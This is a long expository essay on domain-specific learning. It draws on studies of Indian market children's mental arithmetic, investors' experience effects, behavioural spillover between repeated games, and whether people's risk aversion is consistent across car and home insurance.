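A sample of five children is too small to settle much. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school. The study compared these children with 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

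Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each child. For example, a customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees in change. In Kolkata, 201 children each handled three such purchases. On each purchase, between 95% and 98% of the children got the right answer within two tries, and most worked it out in their heads.

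The same children then took a written test from India's national survey of schooling. Only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. Yet only 13% had left school before finishing the year when pupils learn division. Reading the problems aloud didn't help, and just 3% solved a division problem in that form.

The results in Delhi, where the researchers also tested schoolchildren, were as follows.

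| Task | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Real purchases | 96–99%; 85% in a later round | – |
| Pretend market, with paper and no time limit | – | 51–69% |
| Pretend market, no paper, four minutes | – | 10% |
| Hypothetical sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |

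Real purchases required no division, so the children's trouble with division might only mean that they never practised it at work. But they subtracted every time they gave change. They got at least 96% of whole purchases right, so they must have got the subtraction right at least that often. The written test asked for two subtractions, and 51% of the children got both right. Even if all the others got one right, the children solved only about three quarters of the individual problems. The comparison slightly favours the market, because Banerjee and colleagues allowed second tries there and accepted prices rounded by up to 5 rupees, as is normal among shopkeepers. This seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

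The two groups also calculated differently. No market child in Delhi wrote anything down during the first round of real purchases. When the researchers asked the market children how they solved hypothetical sales, many described breaking a hard calculation into easier ones, such as 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. Some rounded as they went, so a child might charge 15 rupees instead of 14 for 0.7 kilograms of cauliflower at 20 rupees a kilogram. The schoolchildren relied on paper and wrote an average of 102 numbers and 22 operations each during the tests. Many of them turned 24 × 8 into a column of eight 24s or a long row of tally marks, which can give the right answer but is too slow when a customer is waiting.

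One problem combined a format familiar from school with a task familiar from the market. A boy called Vishal has 200 rupees and buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. A kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. The children had to work out how much money he would have left. His peas come to 45 rupees and his tomatoes to 18, which leaves 137. Without paper, 36% of the market children solved this on the first try, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren. After a second try, with a hint to break the problem down and round the prices, the figures were 50% and 5%.

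Market children who still attended school did no better on Vishal's shopping than those who had left, although they did almost twice as well on abstract problems. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned children to stay in school or leave. But if the extra schooling had improved their arithmetic in general, it should have helped with both tasks.

### Memory, motivation and nerves

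The market children could not have relied on remembered prices alone, because the customers avoided common quantities such as 500 grams or a kilogram. The children could also answer questions about hypothetical sales. In Delhi, 96% answered correctly about goods they sold at their usual price, and 88% did so when the price was new. But only 63% succeeded when the question involved a single new good sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by the kilogram, even though this required no more steps. Market arithmetic therefore extends to new problems, but becomes less reliable as they differ more from the child's usual sales.

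A lack of motivation does not explain the poor results in school arithmetic either. Banerjee and colleagues offered a random half of the market children in Delhi 10 rupees for each correct answer, but the money made no detectable difference to their scores. Prizes also did not detectably help the schoolchildren.

Children might also do badly on school problems because they expect to fail. To test this, the researchers encouraged some market children by praising their mental arithmetic, and gave some of them market problems first to put them at ease. The children reported somewhat less stress on average, but their abstract subtraction scores were no better and, if anything, slightly lower.

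The wording of the problems mattered less than the large differences in the table suggest. When the researchers gave market children concrete and abstract addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, the children solved 72% of the concrete ones and 64% of the abstract ones. Schoolchildren showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, solving 73% of the concrete problems and 78% of the abstract ones. Esther Duflo, one of the economists who ran the study, told MIT News that schoolchildren do worse when they move from an abstract problem to a concrete one. This is true on average, but the same schoolchildren got 96% of the hypothetical sales right when they had paper and unlimited time. They mainly lacked a method that works quickly and without paper.

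### Why two methods can stay apart

Banerjee and colleagues think that market children do badly on abstract problems because they switch to school methods they have not mastered. The children's use of paper fits this explanation. In Delhi, only 4% used paper for a hypothetical sale of their own goods, but 41% used it for two goods sold in unfamiliar units, and 58% for problems with no concrete setting. The children used school methods more often as the questions became more like schoolwork, even though many of them had a better method available.

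The market and the classroom reward different methods of arithmetic. A customer wants a quick total and will accept 15 rupees for 14 rupees' worth of cauliflower, but a teacher would mark 15 as wrong and may want to see the written steps. Children don't have to do long division for customers or serve impatient shoppers in class. A child can therefore improve at both kinds of arithmetic for years without learning to use one to help with the other. This is similar to the first and third steps of the argument from local learning, that feedback corrects people only on the problems they face and that problems from different settings seldom come up together.

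But a market child could get better marks by using the market method in a school test. The researchers suggested to some market children that they think of an abstract problem in terms of familiar goods. Their success rate changed by −2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 5. However, a single hint during a test is not much teaching. In two later trials in Delhi, young children played group games that alternated between intuitive and abstract mathematics, and this curriculum led to lasting improvements in both.

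Some transfer also happens without special teaching. Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* describes child candy sellers who used some of their street mathematics on school problems, and schooled sellers who used limited parts of their school mathematics at work. In later experiments, behaviour learned in one game sometimes carried over to another, so people do not always form a different habit for each setting.

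The market children show that one person can know two methods for closely related problems and fail to use the better one. This is not evidence that a person can hold conflicting preferences, because a child who gives correct change and then fails at written subtraction would presumably agree that each problem has only one right answer. The schoolchildren are even weaker evidence of conflict, because most of them had never learned the market method.

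### Lessons from good and bad years

Investors also learn in particular settings, but what they learn is harder to check. A child finds out at once if a customer objects to a price, while an investor can believe for decades that shares are a bad investment. *Experience Effects in Finance* (Malmendier, 2021) reviews evidence that people give extra weight to returns, inflation and crises they have lived through, even when they could easily look up what happened before. Economists call this an experience effect.

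Researchers usually describe it with a weighted average. Suppose a person has lived through n years of returns. The weight she gives to the return k years ago, with k = 0 for the current year, is

w(k) = (n − k)^λ / [n^λ + (n − 1)^λ + … + 1^λ]

Years before her birth get no weight. If λ is 0, all the years of her life count equally, and if λ is greater than 0, recent years count more. In Malmendier's example, λ is 1 and a share pays a dividend of 6 in each of the first two years and 12 in the third.

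| Years lived through | Weights, latest year first | Expected dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 9 |

All three people know about the same dividends, but the youngest expects a third more than the oldest. The disagreement never fully disappears, because new people with short memories keep arriving.

Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested this idea on American households surveyed between 1960 and 2007. They calculated the return on shares that each person had lived through and asked whether it predicted who owned any. People at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were 10.2 percentage points more likely to own shares than people at the 10th percentile, a large effect given that the average rate of ownership was 34.2%. The comparison controls for age, income, wealth and survey year. Among people who invested in the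 stock market, those who had experienced poor returns also put a smaller share of their savings into it.

The best estimate of λ was about 1.3. At this value, a person who has lived through 30 years of returns gives the latest year a weight of about 7.4%, compared with 3.8% for someone who has lived through 60. If returns had been the same every year and then fell by 40 percentage points in the latest year, the younger person's experienced return would fall by 3 points and the older person's by 1.5. In a separate survey, a 1-point difference in experienced returns was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.6 points in the return people expected over the next year. On that basis, the crash would lower the younger person's forecast by about 1.6 points and the older person's by 0.8.

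The same two economists found a similar pattern for prices in *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2016). They used 57 years of American survey data to show that young people revise their inflation forecasts more strongly than older people do when inflation surprises them.

### One market at a time

*Depression Babies* found an effect of about the same size for bonds. By the same comparison, moving from poor to good experienced bond returns raised the chance of owning bonds by 11.4 percentage points, from an average of 37.6%. But people who had lived through poor returns on shares were no less likely to own bonds, and poor returns on bonds did not predict who owned shares.

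This is evidence against the popular idea that a crash makes people more cautious in general. A person who became more averse to all risk should have avoided long-term bonds as well, since their prices can also fall sharply. The same evidence makes it less likely that people who grew up in the 1930s avoided shares because they were poorer than the survey could measure, or because their parents had taught them thrift. In either case, both kinds of experience should predict both kinds of investment.

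However, this separation need not be a mistake. A fall in share prices is stronger evidence about shares than about bonds, so a perfectly rational investor might also revise only her view of shares. The separation is an error only if she knows that the two markets tend to fall together and still ignores one when she thinks about the other. Malmendier defines experience effects as confined to a domain in this stronger sense, meaning that people fail to connect two risks they know are related. The ownership data do not show that this happens, because they do not record whether people believed the two markets were connected.

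It is also unclear what counts as one market. Malmendier describes a study by Xing Huang in which investors who had earned good returns in an industry were more likely to invest in it again, which suggests that the boundaries may be narrower than shares as a whole. Malmendier also points out that bonds and shares have separate analysts and news coverage. People might separate the two less in a country with many convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares. These suggestions are sensible, but until somebody can say in advance where one domain ends, almost any pattern of transfer could fit the theory.

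### Different information or different weights?

People of different ages may know different things. Someone who has never looked up the returns from before her birth could reason well from the years she remembers and still disagree with her grandmother. She would be a bounded learner with a small sample.

Giving recent years more weight is consistent with this explanation. If markets change, old returns are a poor guide to future ones, and a good statistician would discount them too. But she would give the returns of 1975 the same weight whether she was born in 1940 or 1980. Differences between age groups are therefore better evidence of an experience effect than the extra weight on recent years alone.

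If missing information were the whole explanation, people who can easily get it should show little or no effect. *Depression Babies* found no clear difference between people with and without a college degree, or between those with more and less money in liquid assets. These are rough measures of access to information, since many graduates have never seen a table of historical returns. The evidence on professionals is more convincing. Malmendier cites a study in which members of the committee that sets American interest rates shifted their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they had lived through, although they have a large staff of economists and access to the historical figures. In another study, young mutual fund managers bought more technology shares during the boom of the late 1990s than older managers did. This is harder to interpret because the young managers might also have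 understood the technology better or had more to gain from a gamble.

Information can still be part of the explanation. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that economic growth during a person's life predicted share ownership among people raised in West Germany, but not among those raised in communist East Germany. If people simply averaged all the growth they had lived through, it should have predicted share ownership in both groups. East Germans may have reasonably concluded that growth under central planning was irrelevant to the stock market. If so, past experience affects people's choices only when they think it is relevant.

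What people do after a loss affects what they learn next. Malmendier asks whether people who leave the stock market after a crash experience the later recovery less closely than those who stay. If so, local learning could preserve a mistake, because staying out would remove feedback that might correct it, such as seeing their own account grow again. Malmendier raises this as a question for future research and does not report a test of it.

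### Beliefs about returns and attitudes to risk

Suppose two people have the same savings and one of them refuses to buy shares. She may think a crash is more likely, or she may mind losing money more. In an expected utility calculation, doubling the probability of a crash from 5% to 10% has the same effect on the crash term as doubling the utility lost in a crash. An observer who sees only that she has no shares cannot tell which explains her decision.

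Malmendier thinks the distinction between beliefs and preferences matters less than economists usually assume, and points out that almost every study of experience effects finds changes in beliefs. But the distinction matters a great deal for the claim that people lack a single utility function. An investor who expects poor returns on shares and good returns on bonds can sensibly own only bonds. Her forecasts may depend too heavily on the years she has lived through, but given those forecasts, her choices still fit one utility function. To find conflicting preferences, researchers would have to measure what the same person believes about each risk, and show that her willingness to take risks still differs between settings after accounting for those beliefs.

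## Playing several games at once

The child market sellers used one kind of arithmetic with customers and another on tests, and many investors seem to learn about shares and bonds separately. But limited memory can also favour a single rule for several settings. A trader who haggles all day and then haggles with her children over bedtime may be saving effort by using the same approach. Most research on when people share a rule between settings has used games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do.

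### Strategies as small machines

In *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, Bednar and Page (2005) describe a man and a woman who share a fishing boat. Each can either help to land large fish, which takes two people and counts as cooperating, or catch small fish alone, which counts as being selfish.

| | She cooperates | She is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | 4 points each | −2 for him, 6 for her |
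| He is selfish | 6 for him, −2 for her | 2 points each |

Each of them earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they are both selfish than if they both cooperate. Economists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. If the same two people play it day after day, it becomes a repeated game, and each can respond to what the other did before. For example, a player who uses the strategy called tit for tat cooperates on the first day and then copies the partner's last action. This strategy amounts to a small machine with two internal states:

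| State | Action today | If the partner cooperates | If the partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | Stay in state 1 | Go to state 2 |
| 2 | Be selfish | Go to state 1 | Stay in state 2 |

Another strategy, grim trigger, has the same two states but no way back from state 2, so a single selfish act ends cooperation for good. A player with only one state must do the same thing every day. Bednar and Page use the number of states as a rough measure of how much thinking a strategy requires.

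Someone who plays several games can use the same states in all of them and start each game in a different state. Suppose a tit-for-tat player starts a second game in state 2, with a partner who is always selfish. The player will stay in state 2, so two states are enough for her to cooperate in one game and be selfish in the other.

### When one rule is enough

Bednar and Page argue that people weigh how well a strategy performs against the effort it takes. The best strategy overall may therefore do poorly in some of the games. Their formal model limits each player to two or three states, but the trade-off is easier to see if each state instead reduces the player's payoff.

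Suppose a woman fishes once a day with a partner who plays tit for tat. She also plays a game that Bednar and Page call self-interest, with a partner who is always selfish. In that game, two selfish players earn 4 points each, and a player who cooperates with a selfish partner earns nothing. Using some invented figures and ignoring the first few days, she earns the following each day:

| Rule | Before costs | If each state costs 3 | If each state costs 1 |
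|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish in both games (one state) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperative in both games (one state) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperative in the boat, selfish in the other game (two states) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 | 6 |

If a state lowers her score by 3 points a day, she does best by being selfish everywhere. This loses her 2 points in the boat but saves her 3. If a state lowers her score by only 1 point, she should treat the two games differently.

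It also matters how often she plays each game. If she fishes three times a day and each state takes 3 points off her total, she ends up with 7 by always being selfish, 9 by always cooperating and 10 by treating the games differently. If each state takes off 5 points, the totals are 5, 7 and 6. She should then go back to a single rule, but this time always cooperate.

In one of Bednar and Page's examples, the couple also gather fruit. If one does the hard work and the other doesn't, the worker loses 2 points and the other gains 10. Otherwise they get 2 each. They do best by taking turns, which gives each an average of 4. Tit for tat achieves this if one player starts by cooperating and the other by being selfish, because each then copies what the other did the day before. Simulated players learned to use tit for tat in both games, and sharing a strategy did not lower their scores.

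In a second example, the other activity is picking cherries or berries. The man always earns more there by being selfish, and the woman's best response is to cooperate anyway. But in the boat she must be selfish when he is, or he could exploit her. She therefore needs one state in which she cooperates whatever he does, another in which she cooperates until he is selfish, and a third in which she is selfish. With only two states each, the simulated players ended up selfish in the boat and earned 2 points a day there instead of 4. An observer might conclude that this couple cares less about working together than the first couple does, although the payoffs from fishing are the same in both examples.

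Two states are enough to reach the highest combined payoff in any one of the model's six games, but they are enough for only 9 of the 15 pairs of games and 5 of the 20 sets of three.

Players also used the same strategy in both games when they had enough states for separate ones. In one of the six games, cooperating every day and taking turns both give an average of 4 points. Simulated players who played only this game mostly took turns, and all of them cooperated in 5% of runs. When they also played the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in both games in 35% of runs. When they also played a game that rewards taking turns, they never settled on cooperation. Bednar and Page suggest that players with a good strategy for one game need only change its starting state to use it in the other. So a shared strategy may be the easiest to find.

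In other simulations, players faced ten games at a time. When five of the ten were prisoner's dilemmas, players cooperated more than 70% of the time in over 70% of runs. When Bednar and Page replaced two of the dilemmas with self-interest games, players cooperated more than half the time in only 3 of 50 runs, although the payoffs in the remaining dilemmas were the same.

### Two games with different partners

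In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) looked for similar effects in 212 University of Michigan students. Forty-eight played one game with one partner, and 164 played two different games at the same time, each with a different partner. Everyone kept the same partners for at least 200 rounds. After that, each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

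| Game | Both cooperate | One selfish, one cooperative | Both selfish | Best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 7 each | 9 and 2 | 10 each | Both selfish |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 each | 10 and 2 | 4 each | Both cooperate |
| Strong alternation | 7 each | 14 and 4 | 5 each | Take turns (9 each on average) |
| Weak alternation | 7 each | 11 and 4 | 5 each | Take turns (7.5 each on average) |

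People reached the best joint result in 54% of rounds when they played one game and 36% when they played two, excluding the self-interest game, which almost everyone played perfectly. The drop could come from cognitive load (mental strain) or from spillover, in which people carry behaviour learned in one situation into another. To separate the two, Bednar and colleagues compared how people played the same game when it was paired with different games.

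| Game and behaviour | Played alone | With one companion | With another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alternation: both cooperate | 33% | 31% (prisoner's dilemma) | 11% (strong alternation) |
| Weak alternation: take turns | 36% | 18% (prisoner's dilemma) | 37% (strong alternation) |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both selfish | 18% | 46% (self-interest) | 23% (strong alternation) |
| Prisoner's dilemma: take turns | 15% | 5% (self-interest) | 21% (strong alternation) |
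| Strong alternation: both cooperate | 5% | 15% (prisoner's dilemma) | 7% (self-interest) |

All five differences between companion games are in the direction that spillover predicts. Strain has the most trouble explaining the results for the prisoner's dilemma. Self-interest is by far the easiest companion game, so people who played it should have had plenty of attention left for the dilemma. Yet both players in a pair were selfish twice as often as when the companion game was strong alternation.

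But the evidence for most of these differences is weak. Only the first is statistically significant over the whole experiment (p = 0.022). The others have p-values of about 0.10 to 0.12, even with one-sided tests. Most pairs of games had only six independent groups of four people. The last difference was clearer in the second hundred rounds, when people cooperated 13% of the time with one companion and 1% with the other (p = 0.013).

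The results for weak alternation also suggest that a companion game mainly suppresses habits that conflict with it. People who played weak alternation alongside the prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often as people who played it alone, but took turns only half as often. Those who played it alongside strong alternation took turns at the usual rate but cooperated much less.

The players saw neutral labels, and the selfish action had the same label and screen position in both games. Some of the selfishness that appeared to carry over could therefore have been a habit of pressing the same button. Swapping the buttons in one game would test this.

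### Which game influences which

Bednar and colleagues predicted the direction of spillover from how much the outcomes of each game varied when people played it alone. They measured this by entropy:

H = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄]

Here the p's are the shares of rounds that ended in each of the four outcomes. H is 0 if every round ends in the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. It was 0.02 for self-interest, 1.68 for both the prisoner's dilemma and strong alternation, and 1.98 for weak alternation. The prediction was that low-entropy games would influence high-entropy ones. This fits the behaviour in self-interest, where both players were selfish about 99% of the time whatever other game they were playing, and in weak alternation, where behaviour changed a lot depending on the other game. In the journal version (2012), Bednar and colleagues conclude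 that common strategies spread from low-entropy games to high-entropy ones but not the other way.

Entropy is a doubtful measure of how demanding a game is, though Bednar and colleagues use it as one. They calculated it from all the pairs of players together, so it is high when pairs settle into different routines, even if each pair's routine is steady. Averaging the entropies of the six separate pairs instead gives about 1.1 for both weak alternation and the prisoner's dilemma, and about 1.6 for strong alternation. Strong alternation also took people the longest, at 2.7 seconds a round, compared with 1.2 for weak alternation and 1.0 for the prisoner's dilemma. A better explanation may be that weak alternation supports several routines that earn almost the same number of points. Taking turns earns 7.5 points a round and cooperating earns 7, so a habit from another game can easily determine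 which routine players adopt. In the self-interest game, one routine is clearly better than any other.

Because both games started together, the experiment could not show directly which behaviour people had learned first. In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games*, Liu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) therefore had each person play one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switch to a new game with one partner while continuing the old game with the other. When the two games were the prisoner's dilemma and an alternation game, people applied strategies from the old game to the new one. When either the old or the new game was the self-interest game, people reached the best joint result in their other game more often than comparison groups did. Having an easy game to play seems to have helped them, whereas in the earlier experiment the self-interest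 game seemed to encourage selfishness in the prisoner's dilemma.

Spillover may also depend on which habit people bring with them. In *Cooperation Spillovers in Coordination Games*, Timothy Cason, Anya Savikhin and Roman Sheremeta studied groups whose members each choose how much effort to make. In one game the payoff depends on the group's median effort. In the other, harder game it depends on the lowest effort, so one member's low effort reduces everyone's payoff. Cooperation learned in the median game carried over to the harder game, though less strongly when the group's members changed. Uncooperative play in the harder game did not carry over to the median game.

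Duffy and Fehr (2014), by contrast, found no spillover between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which neither player can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, but someone who cooperates alone does badly. People who had learned to cooperate in the stag hunt did not go on cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and selfish play in the dilemma did not persist in the stag hunt. They conclude that the payoffs mattered far more than the players' earlier experience. But Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that people who had played a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation was easy to sustain cooperated more in a later one where it was difficult, and that the effect lasted.

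Chang's two games were both prisoner's dilemmas, while Duffy and Fehr changed whether a player could gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Duffy and Fehr also matched people at random with anonymous partners, whereas the Michigan students kept the same partners. A habit may persist more easily between lasting partners, who can settle into a routine, but these experiments do not isolate that factor.

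### Two games with the same partner

People often deal with one another in several ways at once. Two neighbours might take turns driving the children to school and also lend each other tools. If one stops returning the tools, the other can stop driving the children in response. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) studied whether people learn to connect their games in this way.

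In one model, a player can give up 1 point so that a partner gains 5 in one game, and give up 1 point so that a partner gains 3 in another. The strategy of someone who plays only one game consists of two numbers, her probability of cooperating if her partner cooperated in the last round and her probability of cooperating if he did not. Someone who plays both games needs eight numbers, because her choice in each game can depend on what her partner did in both. She treats the games as independent if her choice in each depends only on the last round of that game.

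The simulated players learn by trial. At each step, the program picks one player and one of that player's games, and draws a random new strategy for that game. The player chooses between the old and new strategies using the formula that describes choices between two symbols in bandit experiments. The formula uses what each strategy earns against the same partners in place of learned values. In the main simulations, players almost always adopt a clearly better strategy and reject a clearly worse one.

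Players with the same partner in both games learned to cooperate fully only if the partner had just cooperated in both. A partner who stopped helping in the smaller game would save 1 point but could lose 8 points of help in the next round instead of 3. These players therefore cooperated more than those who played only one game. Players with a different partner in each game hardly connected the two games but cooperated less than those who played only one. When Rossetti and colleagues forced everyone to treat the games as independent, these differences disappeared.

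Different partners may have done badly because they had more strategies to search through. A partner gains by cooperating only if doing so raises your chance of cooperating by more than the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/5 in the larger game. About 32% of random strategies for that game alone are responsive enough. The figure falls to about 25% if a strategy also reacts to an unrelated partner who cooperates half the time. In the smaller game, it falls from 22% to 13%. A learner who could react to everything may therefore take longer to find a rule that works.

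Rossetti and colleagues then added memory errors. With some probability, a player remembered both outcomes of the last round but confused which game each belonged to. This does no harm if both outcomes were the same, or if the player responds the same way to selfishness in either game. The errors slightly reduced cooperation when the games were played with different partners, because players sometimes punished the wrong person, but increased it when both games were played with the same partner. A player who can't remember which game the partner was selfish in has more reason to use a rule that treats both cases alike, and this rule happens to support cooperation.

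The researchers tested the model on 316 students at the University of Exeter, who played for at least 20 rounds. Helping took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 4 points in one game and 3 in the other.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger benefit | 79% | 61% | 62% |
| Smaller benefit | 70% | 54% | 52% |

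As predicted, people let what happened in one game affect their choices in the other mainly when they had the same partner in both. In the game with the smaller benefit, they cooperated about 88% of the time if the partner had cooperated in both games in the last round, but only about 45% if the partner had cooperated in that game and been selfish in the other. With different partners, the figures were about 82% and 72%, and the evidence for a connection between the games was weak.

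However, connecting the games did not increase cooperation, contrary to the model's prediction. People who played two games cooperated less than people who played one, whoever their partners were. This difference appeared in the first round, before anyone could respond to a partner or carry over a habit formed during the experiment. Making two decisions at once seems to have changed how people approached both.

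These results do not contradict the Michigan findings on spillover between different partners. Rossetti and colleagues measured whether people reacted in one game to the last move in the other. Someone with a general habit of cooperating would show no such reaction. Cooperation was also the best joint result in both of their games, so habits did not conflict as they did in the Michigan experiment, which paired games with different solutions.

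### One rule as a commitment

The trader who haggles with her children saves effort by using one rule for several situations, and so does the man in Aumann's example who carries his umbrella everywhere. Heller and Winter describe a different advantage of using one rule, which is that other people respond to it. Suppose two players face these two games equally often, with no repetition.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
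|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 9 each |
| One is selfish | 9.5 for the selfish player, 0 for the other | 8.5 for the selfish player, 0 for the other |
| Both are selfish | 1 each | 1 each |

If the players treat the games separately, they will both be selfish in the dilemma. Even if they cooperate in the stag hunt, they average only (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 points. But each player might have to act the same way in both games. Then, if the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 9 points and being selfish earns an average of (9.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 9. Neither player gains by being selfish, so both can cooperate in both games and earn 9.

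A player who secretly told the games apart could do better still, averaging 9.25 points by being selfish in the dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. But in Heller and Winter's model, players first choose how to group the games, and each sees the other's choice before they play. If either separates the games, both are selfish in both games and earn 1 point. The single rule therefore works as a commitment because the other player can see it. It also requires that the dilemma be no more common than the stag hunt. If three quarters of the games were dilemmas, a player who was always selfish with a cooperative partner would average 9.25 points, more than 9.

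Players in this model can group games together even if they understand each game and have ample memory. Heller and Winter mention a chain store that refuses a late return because "it is against our policy", even in exceptional circumstances. The manager may see that this customer is different. Heller and Winter also show that the advantage of grouping games depends on how far the players' interests align. Grouping doesn't raise anyone's average payoff if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and players do best by treating each game separately if every game has an outcome that is best for both.

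### How learners group situations

Limited resources can therefore make people too uniform as well as too inconsistent. The woman who is selfish in both games loses points in the boat because she uses one rule too widely. In the argument from local learning, a person instead keeps two rules that conflict. A theory that allows both problems has to specify in advance which situations a learner will group together, so that it predicts when each problem will occur. Otherwise it could explain any behaviour after the fact.

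Consistent behaviour is not always evidence of a single utility function. Someone who is selfish in every game may have stable selfish preferences, or may have learned to be selfish in games that rewarded it and never developed another rule. One way to tell is to raise the reward for cooperating in one game. Someone acting on well-informed preferences should cooperate as soon as it becomes worthwhile, while someone acting on habit may stay selfish for some time. In Bednar and Page's simulations, players who had learned to take turns in many games often kept doing so after some of those games changed, even though players starting afresh would have learned a better strategy.

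The costs and benefits give one prediction. Suppose that a shared rule loses d points each time a situation arises, the situation arises f times a day, and a separate rule costs k points a day to maintain. The separate rule is worth having if

f × d > k

People should therefore have special rules for common situations and those where mistakes are serious, and general rules for the rest. Heller and Winter describe a model by Larry Samuelson in which people treat different kinds of bargaining alike to leave more attention for competitive tournaments. But a learner can't apply the formula without knowing d, and someone who always uses the shared rule never finds out what a separate rule would have earned. How the learner groups situations may then depend on which rule came first.

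Bednar, Jones-Rooy and Page (2015), in *Choosing a future based on the past*, model players who meet new games one at a time. Players start each new game with a strategy from an earlier game, preferably the most similar one, and then learn from the results. The first game has no lasting effect if the new game has one strategy that is best whatever the partner does and also gives the best joint result. If the new game has several stable ways to play, the order in which players meet the games can determine which one they settle on. Players who had learned to take turns could even become more selfish in a stag hunt than players who had learned to be selfish.

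This account needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In *When Order Affects Performance*, Bednar and Page (2018) use families of games that differ in a single payoff, so researchers can calculate the distance between two games from that difference before anyone plays. But people may judge similarity by something other than payoffs. Bednar and Page's earlier paper describes an experiment in which the Orma of Kenya could contribute money to a common fund. They called it "the harambee game", after their communities' collections for building roads or schools, and gave an average of 58%. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many people turned down unusually generous offers in the ultimatum game. The researcher who worked with them attributed the refusals to local customs under which a large gift puts the recipient in debt.

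People can also group situations when predicting what others will do, without acting the same way in all of them. In a model by Philippe Jehiel that Bednar and colleagues describe, a player forms one estimate of how others behave across several situations but chooses separately in each. Someone might expect all shopkeepers to be equally honest, for example, yet check her change only after expensive purchases. To learn which situations a person has grouped, an experimenter should therefore record what she does and also ask what she expects her partners to do.

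An experimenter could test these ideas against one another by teaching people one game and then giving them two new ones. One would have nearly the same payoffs but a different story and layout, and the other would have the same story and layout but different payoffs. If behaviour carried over mainly to the game with similar payoffs, people would be grouping games by payoffs. If it carried over mainly to the game that looked the same, they would be grouping by appearance, and a theory of local learning would have to describe how situations look to the learner as well as their payoffs.

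## Risk-taking by the same person in different domains

If an investor avoids shares because she minds losing money rather than because she expects a crash, her caution comes from her utility function. If the same function governs all her choices about money, she should also be cautious when she insures her car, her home and her health. Economists have tested this with records of people who made several such choices, and psychologists have tested it by giving the same people dozens of measures of risk-taking.

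### What a deductible reveals

A person is risk-averse if she prefers a certain sum of money to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. In expected utility theory, this happens when each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Economists often use the formula

u(w) = −e^(−rw)

Here w is her wealth in dollars and r is her level of risk aversion. The higher r is, the more she will pay to avoid a given risk.

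An insurance deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household can choose a deductible of $1,000 or $250 on each of two policies, one for its car and one for its home. The household makes at most one claim a year on each policy, and every loss is larger than $1,000.

| | Car | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Extra premium for the lower deductible | $60 | $60 |
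| Chance of a claim in a year | 5% | 3% |
| Average saving from the lower deductible | $37.50 | $22.50 |
| The household chooses | $1,000 | $250 |
| Its level of risk aversion, r | At most 0.00078 | At least 0.00158 |

The household would be indifferent between the two car deductibles if

e^(60r) × (0.95 + 0.05e^(250r)) = 0.95 + 0.05e^(1000r)

The solution is r ≈ 0.00078. A more risk-averse household would have paid the extra $60, so this household's r is at most 0.00078. The same calculation for the home gives 0.00158. The household did pay the extra $60 there, so its r would have to be at least 0.00158, and no single level of risk aversion fits both choices.

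But this assumes that the household knows its chances of a claim. If it thought the chance of a claim on its home was 6%, any r above about 0.00049 would justify the lower deductible. Any r between 0.00049 and 0.00078 would then fit both choices.

Researchers have used two kinds of test. A test of levels checks whether one value of r fits all of a person's choices, as in this example. A test of ranks checks whether people who are more cautious than others about their cars are also more cautious than others about their homes. If everyone were twice as risk-averse about homes as about cars, no single r would fit any person's choices, but people's ranks would be the same in both domains. Stable ranks are therefore weaker evidence for a single utility function than stable levels, but the rank test is less sensitive to mistaken beliefs that everyone shares.

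### Cars and homes

In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether a single level of risk aversion could explain the three deductibles that each household had chosen for its car and home insurance. They assumed that each household maximises expected utility and knows its own claim rate for each type of coverage, then worked out which levels of risk aversion could explain each choice. The data did not fit a single level per household, and many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. The result held under several alternative assumptions.

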